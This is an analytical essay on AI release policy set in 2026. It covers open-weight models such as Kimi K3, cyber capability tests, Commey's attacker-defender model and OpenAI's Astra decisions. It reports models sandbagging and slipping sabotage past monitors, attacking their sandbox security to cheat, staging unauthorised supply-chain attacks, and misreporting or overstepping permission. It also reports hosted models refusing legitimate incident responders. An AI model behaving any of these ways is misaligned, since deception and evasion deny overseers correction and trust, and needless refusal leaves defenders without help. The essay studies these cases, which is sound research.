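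Mistral's hosted preview was a short staged release. The company had promised to release the weights by the end of October and did so on the 29th, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* confirms. It spent the three weeks before that training the model further, guided partly by customers' feedback. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, this raised the model's score on a terminal programming test from 28% to 41%.

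Large 4 does well on most of the five criteria. Customers can keep, modify and run it on their own machines, and its developer is subject to European law. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral trained the model in its own European data centres, though on 3,800 chips from the American company Nvidia, and that the model trails the best Chinese open models.

Running it is expensive. The examples in its documentation use eight graphics processors, and even the compressed version needs four recent Nvidia ones. In Dutchcowboys' *Mistral Large 4*, Simon Koolstra of the consultancy Rewire thinks it is harder to check that every application still works after a change of model, which many large firms lack the staff to do.

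The licence lets anyone use the model commercially, but a company needs a separate licence from Mistral to offer it as a service to others. A small organisation without servers, such as the clinic, can therefore choose only among hosts that Mistral has approved. On freedom from a single supplier, Large 4 might score 40 for the clinic and 70 for the hospital group.

Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models, but concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. If researchers found a way past these safeguards, Mistral could only fix its own hosted version and warn its licensed hosts.

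## Kimi K3 in July 2026: whom does withholding delay?

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. At first customers could use it only through Moonshot's service. The company published the weights on 27 July, while the US government was debating whether to block or discourage the use of Chinese open models.

Withholding a model makes other people wait for one as good, some much longer than others. Commey, whose formula for a defenders' head start appeared in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, also built a broader model that compares release policies by how long each group of attackers and defenders would have to wait. K3 suits the question well because it ended the wait for anyone with enough computers to run it.

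### What Moonshot released

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) concedes that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but claims that it consistently beats the other models tested. Independent rankings are similar. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one index of professional work and second only to Fable 5 on another.

K3 outscored Fable 5 on some tests, though not always on equal terms. In a test of long programming jobs, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35, but Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered its score.

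K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion at a time. The download is 1.56 terabytes, nearly 100 times the memory that OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model needs. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI processors). A bank or a government laboratory might own that many, but a small hospital will not.

Most people who want K3 will therefore rent it from a cloud company. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that a business selling access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue exceeds $20 million a year. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi’s Tightrope*, call this threshold "comically low", since nearly every cloud platform that resells models is above it. They add that such agreements give the US government something to restrict. Anyone can use K3 internally without paying,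 so for the bank it does well on the sovereignty criteria from the Fable 5 case. A clinic would depend on a host, which would need Moonshot's consent and would rely on the US government not restricting their agreement.

Moonshot had commercial reasons to publish. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the model on their own computers. Graham and Xu add that Moonshot's first model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones.

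### Safety tests

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives results for 45 capability benchmarks and has no section on safety. Moonshot reports no safety tests in the launch announcement either, but it warns there that K3 can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. It advises users to set explicit limits, which each operator of the published weights has to do separately.

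Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 before its weights came out and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They asked K3 to write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for hacking in June. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choosing on the target, which those models achieved in 20 of the 41 cases on average and K3 in none.

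The institutes also tested K3 on the same simulated 32-step attack on a company network that they had used for Mythos Preview. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, anyone could download a model that could also complete it, though less reliably.

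K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, so the scores measure what the models could do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The assessment was preliminary. K3's overall rating rests on the V8 test alone, and the simulated network had no defenders.

The test had little chance of affecting the release. Moonshot had promised at launch to publish the weights by 27 July, and it kept to that date. The results gave defenders four days' warning.

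One independent audit, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), followed on 10 August. It compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, where a filter screens requests, with the published weights running elsewhere without a filter. This is the right comparison for a release decision because it could show how much protection is lost when the weights are released. But step-by-step reasoning was on in the first version and off in the second, so a difference between them might not come from the filter.

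### Four to seven months behind

In July Britain's AISI also estimated how far open models as a group trail closed ones. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches an open model with a closed one that performs about as well and counts the months between their releases.

GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. It matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on longer simulated attacks. These comparisons give the headline lag of four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

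The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which AISI points out:

- The evidence from simulated attacks is thinner, because there were few of them. A model that stalls halfway may also be bad at long plans, not at hacking.
- The testers did not tune the open models for the tasks, so they may slightly underestimate them.
- The results cover hacking only and do not carry over to biology or anything else.
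- GLM-5.2 caught up with closed models from February 2026 and earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then made unusually large advances in April, and nobody knows whether open models will match those as quickly.

The headline also understates how far behind the other open model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models.

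K3 came out too late for the study, but its results on the network attack allow a rough check. K3 completed an average of 17 steps, close to the 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. That puts K3 about five months behind, within the institute's range.

Open models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute ran the open models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed. K3's price advantage is smaller, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

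Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the study in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), and concluded that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and the "lawless openly diffused frontier" is shrinking. "Controllable" is a little too strong, since closed models carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face.

A developer can't use the lag between release dates to infer how long any one group will wait for a model. A spy agency may steal a closed model in its first week, while a volunteer who maintains free software may not be able to afford to run an open model until a year after its release.

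### Three groups, three waits

In a single-author preprint, Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or turn to a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are scattered across many organisations, and many have neither the money nor the contacts to find a substitute.

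If a developer withholds its model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute after a random delay. In Commey's baseline, the attackers take about 12.6 months on average and the defenders about 17.1, so withholding leaves the attackers better equipped for roughly four and a half months.

Release gives a group something new only if it would otherwise still be waiting. The capability that release adds, measured *t* years later, is

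q × e^(−λt)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group and λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. The term e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute after *t* years. Commey's rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, with *q* = 1, release adds 0.39 to the attackers' capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders'. The defenders gain more because they would take longer to find a substitute.

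So restriction favours sophisticated attackers over defenders whenever the attackers find substitutes faster. This is nearly true by definition, and Commey concedes that the results are elementary. But it means that a developer that withholds a model to slow the most dangerous attackers may mainly slow their victims.

Release can also help attackers more than defenders. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2, release adds 0.82 for attackers and 0.22 for defenders. Attackers can gain more even if they find substitutes faster, provided the model is much more useful to them. With rates of 2 for attackers and 0.5 for defenders, and a model five times as useful for attack as for defense, release adds 0.68 for attackers and 0.61 for defenders.

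Opportunistic attackers are the main difficulty in using this formula to argue for open weights. They hardly look for substitutes, so λ is close to zero and release gives them almost the full value of the model.

### Scoring four policies

Commey compares four policies:

- Under controlled access, the developer hosts the model or admits only approved users.
- Under defender-first access, selected defenders have the model for a time, and then the developer publishes the weights with safeguards.
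- With safeguarded open weights, the developer publishes at once and includes safeguards such as refusal training.
- With minimally restricted open weights, it publishes at once with almost none.

The welfare of each policy is its benefits minus its harms. Benefits include privacy, competition and local control. The largest harm is usually damage from sophisticated attackers, which grows at an increasing rate as their lead over defenders widens. Misuse by opportunistic attackers adds a steady loss each year. Irreversible loss is a one-off amount for harm that persists because nobody can recall the weights. Commey discounts the future at 35% a year, so later gains and losses count for less.

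Commey reports the totals in the last column below. The other columns come from putting the paper's baseline values into its formulas.

| Policy | Benefits | Sophisticated attackers | Casual misuse | Irreversible loss | Delay | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first | 0.752 | −1.038 | −0.401 | −0.208 | −0.172 | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open | 0.971 | −1.030 | −0.673 | −0.380 | 0 | −1.112 |
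| Controlled | 0.229 | −1.617 | −0.071 | 0 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted | 1.143 | −0.807 | −1.771 | −0.520 | 0 | −1.955 |

The units have no meaning outside the model, and all the totals are negative, so only the differences between totals matter. Commey chose every input as an illustration and estimated none of them from data.

Controlled access does worst against sophisticated attackers, because they find substitutes while most defenders are still waiting for access. Releasing the weights with minimal restrictions does best against these attackers but ranks last overall, because the harm from casual misuse outweighs all the gains. The ranking therefore depends heavily on casual misusers, who don't feature in the usual argument about spies and rival states.

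The table also supports safeguards that experts can remove. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers strip them at no cost, but that the safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse. That saves about 1.10 compared with minimally restricted weights. The safeguards also hinder legitimate users, which weakens defence and reduces benefits, but this offsets only about 0.40 of the saving.

The 62% figure looks optimistic, given how often people have downloaded altered versions of other open models. A casual attacker does not need to remove a safeguard if someone else has already done it. If safeguards deter less than about 42% of casual misuse, controlled access becomes a better choice than immediate release with safeguards.

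Casual misuse about 58% greater than in the baseline would have the same effect, as would an irreversible loss of more than 0.73 instead of 0.38. In all three cases the defender-first policy stays ahead of both other policies.

Its lead, however, depends partly on the discount rate. The best window in the baseline lasts 1.72 years, and discounting alone shrinks the irreversible loss from 0.38 to 0.208 by the end of it. Someone who thinks a permanent loss is just as bad if it starts two years from now would count it in full, and the same window would then score −1.239, below immediate safeguarded release. Commey also warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation, since the model did not allow windows longer than two years.

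The baseline favours controlled access by setting its irreversible loss at zero. But a hosted model can be stolen, and a government can suddenly cut off everyone who relies on it, as happened with Fable 5. Commey varies the loss figure in later calculations.

### How far the assumptions decide the answer

Commey varied thirteen of the inputs together in 2,048 combinations and recorded which policy came first in each. With the middle set of input ranges, safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of the combinations, defender-first access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

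Commey then repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of cases with the narrow ranges and 32.3% with the wide ones, so an analyst could quadruple its share by widening the ranges, without any new evidence. Safeguarded open weights had the largest share with all three sets of ranges, but with the wide ranges they led by only 33.4% to 32.3%.

These shares are not probabilities. Winning 43.6% of the combinations does not give safeguarded release a 43.6% chance of being right, because nobody knows how likely each combination is to resemble the real world.

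The exercise is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access came out best in 25.3% of cases where attackers found substitutes slowly and 12.9% where they found them quickly. Its share rose from 2.5% at the lowest level of casual misuse to 38.2% at the highest, and fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of release grew. The question in Commey's title therefore affects the answer less than how many casual attackers a release creates and how much good it does. Commey lists the number of casual attackers among the quantities that nobody has measured.

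Commey's baseline assumes that everyone can use published weights on the day they appear, but Commey also tested delays between publication and use. When both sides receive the weights on the same day, immediate safeguarded release beats a defender-first window only if defenders get the model working sooner than sophisticated attackers do. Because of K3's size, the side that can assemble 64 accelerators first has the advantage. A large security company might be first, but a hospital is unlikely to be.

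### The defenders Hugging Face could not reach

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how waiting can affect a defender who supposedly already has access. The company's staff had to find out which passwords and keys the intruder had obtained and what traces would reveal the intruder elsewhere.

An investigator using a model has to show it the attack itself. The staff's requests therefore contained real attack commands, exploit code and messages between the intruder and its control servers, and the hosted models refused those requests.

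Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2 for the work, running it on its own computers. This also kept it from having to send stolen credentials and other sensitive evidence to an outside company, as it would have with a hosted model, even one that answered every question.

The loose safeguards that made GLM-5.2 useful also help attackers. CAISI found that they allow the model to help develop exploits and block fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards do. CAISI's tests also suggested that GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but anyone who runs the model can get around its safeguards.

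Before July, a developer could have assumed that hosted models would always help legitimate responders when it mattered. The episode disproved that assumption, but it leaves unknown how often hosted models refuse such responders, how long a provider would have taken to make an exception, and how much the investigation would have suffered without GLM-5.2. Commey notes that nobody ran the same evidence through several models under controlled conditions.

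It is also unclear how much the release of GLM-5.2 contributed, because DeepSeek V4-Pro was already available and Hugging Face might have managed with that. Analysts who estimate the marginal risk of a release by comparing it with existing models should estimate its benefits the same way. On that basis, Hugging Face's experience is good evidence for having some capable open model, but weaker evidence for publishing any particular new one.

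There are ways to help such defenders without publishing anything. Commey suggests that providers could offer identified incident responders an emergency mode, with a separate workspace, a log that nobody can alter and a review afterwards. Alternatively, a trusted operator could keep a copy of the model on its own machines and not share it. Either option would have served Hugging Face, but not an organisation that nobody had approved beforehand.

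### The July letter and Washington

On 24 July, three days before the K3 weights appeared, a group of companies published an open letter urging Washington not to place sweeping restrictions on downloadable models. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that the letter went from 25 to 50 signatories within a day, and that OpenAI, Google, AMD, Cisco and GitHub were among those who joined. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, backed the campaign. The signatories argued that open weights support innovation and security research and let organisations run AI on private infrastructure.

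The Hugging Face episode gives some support to the last two of these arguments. Many of the companies also stand to gain. Nvidia and AMD sell the processors people need to run their own models, and K3 needs many of them.

OpenAI's support is harder to interpret. The company mostly sells hosted models, though it also published gpt-oss. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had just warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". The two positions are compatible, since a person can oppose a ban on something without wanting it to dominate.

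Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. Anthropic has argued since 2024 that the requirements on a model should grow with its capability, which would spare weak open models but could rule out strong ones. It also had a more immediate grievance against Moonshot, which it and American officials accused of training K3 on Fable 5's answers. The White House added that Moonshot had used Nvidia hardware it was not supposed to have. Moonshot had not publicly responded when the weights came out.

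Fable 5 had been available to the public for only about 18 days when K3 launched, so if the accusation is true, Moonshot either worked very quickly or had some other access to the model. It would also mean that hosting gives a developer less control than it seems to, because the developer can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall answers that a competitor has already collected.

American concern about dependence on China has a factual basis. According to The Indian Express, US businesses account for 30–46% of enterprise use of Chinese open models through gateways such as OpenRouter. In *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, Feng (2026) links the growing adoption of these models abroad to worries in Washington about China's progress. Even American companies that run K3 themselves would rely on Moonshot to publish a successor.

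The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models and the spread of American technology among allies, but US export controls are meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. Since January 2026, the government has considered some sales of older chips case by case. The controls may slow the training of the next model like K3, but they don't affect whether a Chinese company can publish weights it has already trained.

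In June 2026, a presidential memorandum required national-security agencies to ensure that no vendor or adversary could disable or substantially change the AI systems their missions depend on. It also allowed them to adapt open-source models where ordinary commercial access was inadequate. This is a sensible precaution, and European officials wanted the same protection that month, when an American order cut them off from Fable 5.

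### What each rule would trade away

Each proposed rule for open weights implies a judgement, usually unstated, about how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. Commey's model helps identify these judgements, even though its numbers are invented.

A ban on using Chinese models in the United States is the easiest to analyse. Suppose a hostile state already has a capability like K3's, so the choice before the government makes no difference to that state. In Commey's model, safeguarded release is then better than control if

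Δb + Δh > Δm + ρ × ΔI

Δb is the yearly gain in benefits such as privacy and competition, and Δh is the yearly harm that newly equipped defenders prevent. Δm is the extra casual misuse, and ΔI is the extra irreversible loss, which the discount rate ρ converts into a yearly amount. With the baseline values the inequality becomes

0.26 + Δh > 0.211 + 0.133

Release is better if the defenders prevent harm of more than 0.084 a year.

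For K3, the right-hand side is now almost zero. The weights are public, so an American ban would not undo the irreversible loss, and criminals who download the model would ignore it. What remains is Δb + Δh, the value of K3 to law-abiding American users. A ban makes sense only if that total is negative, meaning that dependence on Moonshot does more harm than the model does good. That may be true for a power company that builds its control room around K3, but it seems unlikely for a security team that wants to read its own attack logs. A ban might also reduce Moonshot's income and discourage later releases, but its supporters would have to show that Moonshot depends enough on American customers for this to happen.

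The letter's position has the opposite weakness. Its signatories reject sweeping restrictions, which leaves room for narrow ones. But a government that imposed no restrictions would be assuming that benefits and defence will outweigh casual misuse and irreversible loss for every future model, including those that can do everything Mythos Preview can. The signatories' examples are mostly benefits that existing open models already provide.

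A capability threshold, which is closer to Anthropic's view, treats all models above a line alike. Commey objects that two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if one has many substitutes and the other has none, or if one can reach defenders faster. Someone who still prefers a threshold must think either that capability is a good enough guide to harm, or that estimates of everything else are too easy to skew. The second reason is hard to dismiss, since a preferred policy's share moved from 7.7% to 32.3% with the choice of ranges.

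Moonshot has since adopted its own rule. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material about hacking from the training of K3.1 Pro to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November. On Moonshot's own test, which nobody outside the company has verified, the filtered model scored 81.0% and a similar unfiltered one scored 90.5%.

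Under this rule a developer may publish any model up to the level of the best existing one, including closed models. The limit rises whenever a closed model improves, which is the same moving-baseline problem that arose with gpt-oss. K3.1 Pro still scored higher than its predecessor on the test, so the hacking ability available to everyone would grow despite the filter. The test also involved finding flaws, which defenders need to do as much as attackers, so some of the 9.5 points were a loss to defenders. Moonshot evidently thought the tradeoff worthwhile, but it did not publish an estimate of what defenders would lose.

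The Chinese government may soon restrict such releases itself. A week before Moonshot's announcement, it proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware and limiting the export of tools that find software flaws. If the final rules cover model weights, American defenders could lose access to Chinese models even if the US government does nothing.

Governments can also try to shorten the defenders' wait. On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks software flaws found with AI, ranks them and passes them to the people who protect government systems and critical infrastructure. Faster repair avoids the trade-off between attackers and defenders better than any rule about weights, since it helps defenders whichever models are public. The announcement included no figures on how many flaws had been fixed.

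Commey recommends that developers and governments write down in advance what would reopen the decision, whatever rule they choose. The suggested triggers are new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised fixes. On 27 July, the first trigger would have applied to every American company withholding a model no better than K3.

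## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026: limits that benefits may not offset

In September 2026 OpenAI made two release decisions that seem to follow different rules. Early in the month it released GPT-6 Astra, although it had rated the model's hacking ability Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. At the end of the month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised.

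In an additive value model, enough benefit can make up for either fault. Many people think some faults should rule out an option however much good it would do. The two decisions give some idea of whether a developer applies such limits in practice.

### Releasing a model rated Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

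Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of it in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another assessment, the model built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

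OpenAI can release a model rated Critical only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considered two ways such harm could happen: criminals might misuse the model, or the model might attack something nobody had asked it to attack.

To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. To deal with unauthorised actions, it added monitors that check the model's reasoning and stop suspicious behaviour. It had also paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August.

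The evidence about unauthorised actions was mixed. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model working on very hard hacking tasks could cheat by attacking the security systems around it. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none, though the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol in what appears to be the same evaluation. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes got sabotage past them.

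Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These attacks tamper with software or services that the victim relies on. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong post, describes several of OpenAI's claims about the model's alignment (how far it does what people want) as unjustified.

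OpenAI clearly didn't treat the Critical rating as a veto, because it let safeguards make up for the model's capability. It is harder to tell whether it also let benefits do so. In its statements of 1 and 3 September, OpenAI said it wanted to spread the benefits of AI and help defenders, but it didn't quantify those benefits or the greatest risk it would have accepted. Benefits played a part in the decision if "sufficiently" means low enough given the model's usefulness, but not if the safeguards had to bring the risk below a fixed limit.

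### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, cites the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It reportedly also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify.

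The model was better in other ways. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that it wrote better and handled long tasks better on its own. It was also less "lazy", OpenAI's term for a model that slackens when a task becomes difficult. That improvement may have been part of the problem, because a model that tries harder to get past obstacles may also try harder to get past a permission check. Mint describes OpenAI as having to choose between persistence and restraint.

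Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Her explanation fits two different decision rules. Under a trade-off, a large enough gain elsewhere could have justified the release, whereas a bar would have ruled it out regardless of the gains.

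OpenAI shelved a more capable model the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often announced products. This looks like a veto, but a company that weighed all the benefits and risks together could have made the same choice if it gave enough weight to staying within scope. OpenAI also gave up fairly little, since it meant to reuse the model's base for further training, according to InfoCity. Outsiders would learn more from a case where holding a model back meant giving up a great deal.

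OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, although it already had monitors that could stop a model from overstepping. *Path to Astra* suggests why, saying that such safeguards "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable. A tendency to exceed its permissions would also affect every customer who gave the model a task, whereas OpenAI could reserve GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability for a few users and sell everyone else the rest of the product.

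The bar may also depend on who uses the model. In a statement quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain called the bar "extremely high" for models that OpenAI ships to users. Jain also wanted internal development to be safe, but did not say the same bar applied there.

### Minimum levels and lexical priority

Several decision rules limit how far one criterion can offset another. Suppose a developer has a model that is good at hacking. The developer can release it in full, release it with restricted hacking abilities, or hold it back. The scores and weights below are invented.

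| Criterion | Weight | Full release | Restricted release | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to ordinary users | 0.40 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Benefit to defenders | 0.25 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Protection from misuse | 0.35 | 10 | 65 | 100 |

In an additive model, restricted release has the highest total, at 73.8. Full release is second at 62.0, well ahead of the third option at 35.0, despite its very poor protection from misuse.

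A minimum level is the simplest form of veto. If the developer requires a score of at least 50 for protection, full release is ruled out, and the developer compares the other two options by their totals as before. The result depends heavily on the minimum chosen. Restricted release just meets a minimum of 65 and has the higher total, so the developer chooses it. Raising the minimum to 66 leaves only holding back, and the total of the chosen option falls from 73.8 to 35.0.

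Under lexical priority, a decision-maker compares options on the most important criterion first and looks at the next only to break a tie. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains. If protection from misuse comes first, holding back beats restricted release by 100 to 65, and it would still win by 100 to 99.9. Since holding a model back nearly always gives the best protection against its misuse, a developer that applied the rule strictly would hardly ever release anything.

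A milder version gives protection priority only up to an adequate level. Among options that reach that level, the developer chooses by comparing everything else. If none reaches it, the developer picks the safest. This is more practical, but somebody again has to decide what is adequate.

### Outranking

Bernard Roy, a French operations researcher, published the first of the ELECTRE methods in 1968. In these methods, the analyst compares options in pairs instead of adding up their scores. One option outranks another if there is enough support for the claim that it is at least as good, and no strong objection to that claim.

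Concordance measures the support for the first option as the total weight of the criteria on which it scores at least as well as the second. Each criterion adds its full weight whatever the margin, so winning by 1 point counts as much as winning by 90. Discordance measures the objection to the first option as the furthest it falls behind the second on any criterion, as a fraction of the scale.

Suppose the analyst requires a concordance of at least 0.6, and lets a discordance of 0.5 or more veto the claim. Full release ties with restricted release for ordinary users and beats it for defenders, so its concordance is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65, which is enough. But it scores 55 points less for protection, and a discordance of 0.55 vetoes the claim. The same steps for every pair give:

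| Claim | Concordance | Discordance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted is at least as good as full | 0.75 | 0.30 | Accepted |
| Full is at least as good as restricted | 0.65 | 0.55 | Vetoed |
| Restricted is at least as good as holding back | 0.65 | 0.35 | Accepted |
| Holding back is at least as good as restricted | 0.35 | 0.90 | Too little support, and vetoed |
| Full is at least as good as holding back | 0.65 | 0.90 | Vetoed |
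| Holding back is at least as good as full | 0.35 | 0.90 | Too little support, and vetoed |

Restricted release outranks both full release and holding back. Those two are incomparable, meaning that neither outranks the other and they are not equally good. Someone could toss a coin between equally good options, but here there is a serious objection to each.

The method cannot rank two of the options, but the developer can ignore this as long as restricted release is available. If the restriction failed, the developer would have to choose between those two. OpenAI may have been in a similar position with GPT-6.1 Astra, if no restriction would have kept the model within its scope. An additive model would have scored full release higher, by 62 to 35.

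A veto in ELECTRE is weaker than a minimum level, because it only blocks the claim that one option outranks another and does not exclude either option. Full release loses in the example only because restricted release outranks it. The weights are swing weights in an additive model but voting strengths in ELECTRE. The example uses the same numbers for both only to keep the comparison short, and an analyst should ask for each set separately.

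Outranking can produce a cycle, a weakness that additive models avoid. Suppose options A, B and C score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three equally weighted criteria. A beats B on two of the three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. If no veto applies, each option outranks one rival and loses to the other, so there is no winner.

### Should some harms be impossible to buy?

The moral argument for vetoes is that the people harmed by a release are often not the people who gain from it, and have not agreed to the exchange. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treated people's rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however worthwhile. On this view, a software company may not sacrifice a hospital patient's safety for its customers' convenience, even if the benefit to customers is much larger than the harm to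 the patient.

A practical argument against such trades should appeal even to people who accept them in principle. Benefits are easy to exaggerate, particularly for a company with a launch date to meet. If benefits cannot offset a failing, nobody has a reason to exaggerate them to excuse it.

The main objection to a veto is that it lets no benefit, however large, offset a risk above the limit. Suppose a rule forbids any release with more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. It would allow a model with a 0.9% chance and almost no benefit, but forbid one with a 1.1% chance that would cure a common cancer. Few people would defend both results, and people accept small risks of death for modest gains in ordinary life, for instance when they drive to a restaurant.

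The rule also depends on what counts as one release, because small risks add up, as they do under the 5% limit on added attacks in the gpt-oss case. Ten releases that each have an independent 0.9% chance of causing a disaster would all pass. Together they have an 8.6% chance of causing at least one, yet the rule would forbid a single release with a much smaller chance than that.

Several vetoes together may also rule out every option. If the developer in the example requires at least 70 for protection and at least 30 for defenders, full and restricted release fail the first test, and holding back fails the second. Someone then has to decide which minimum to relax, the kind of trade-off the vetoes were supposed to prevent.

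A supporter can reply that a rule may give absurd answers in rare cases and still do better than calculations that people get wrong or manipulate in common ones. This reply is good when the harm is irreversible and the estimates are poor, as with an attack on a country's power grid, but much weaker for faults that a developer can measure well and correct quickly. Later ELECTRE methods also reduce the sensitivity to a single threshold by letting an objection grow gradually with the size of the shortfall.

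### Thresholds that developers can change

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote limits of this kind into their safety policies, and both later changed them.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was rated "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was rated "high" or lower. The April 2025 revision instead required safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. Both versions allowed safeguards to offset a dangerous capability, but only the first set a rating that the remaining risk could not exceed.

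The 2025 version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A competitor's release might therefore change a limit that benefits to customers could not.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning behind such a change resembles the marginal-risk argument, since pausing alone may hurt a company while protecting hardly anyone. That argument is fair for a single company, but it means the pledge worked as a veto only until keeping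 it would do the company substantial harm.

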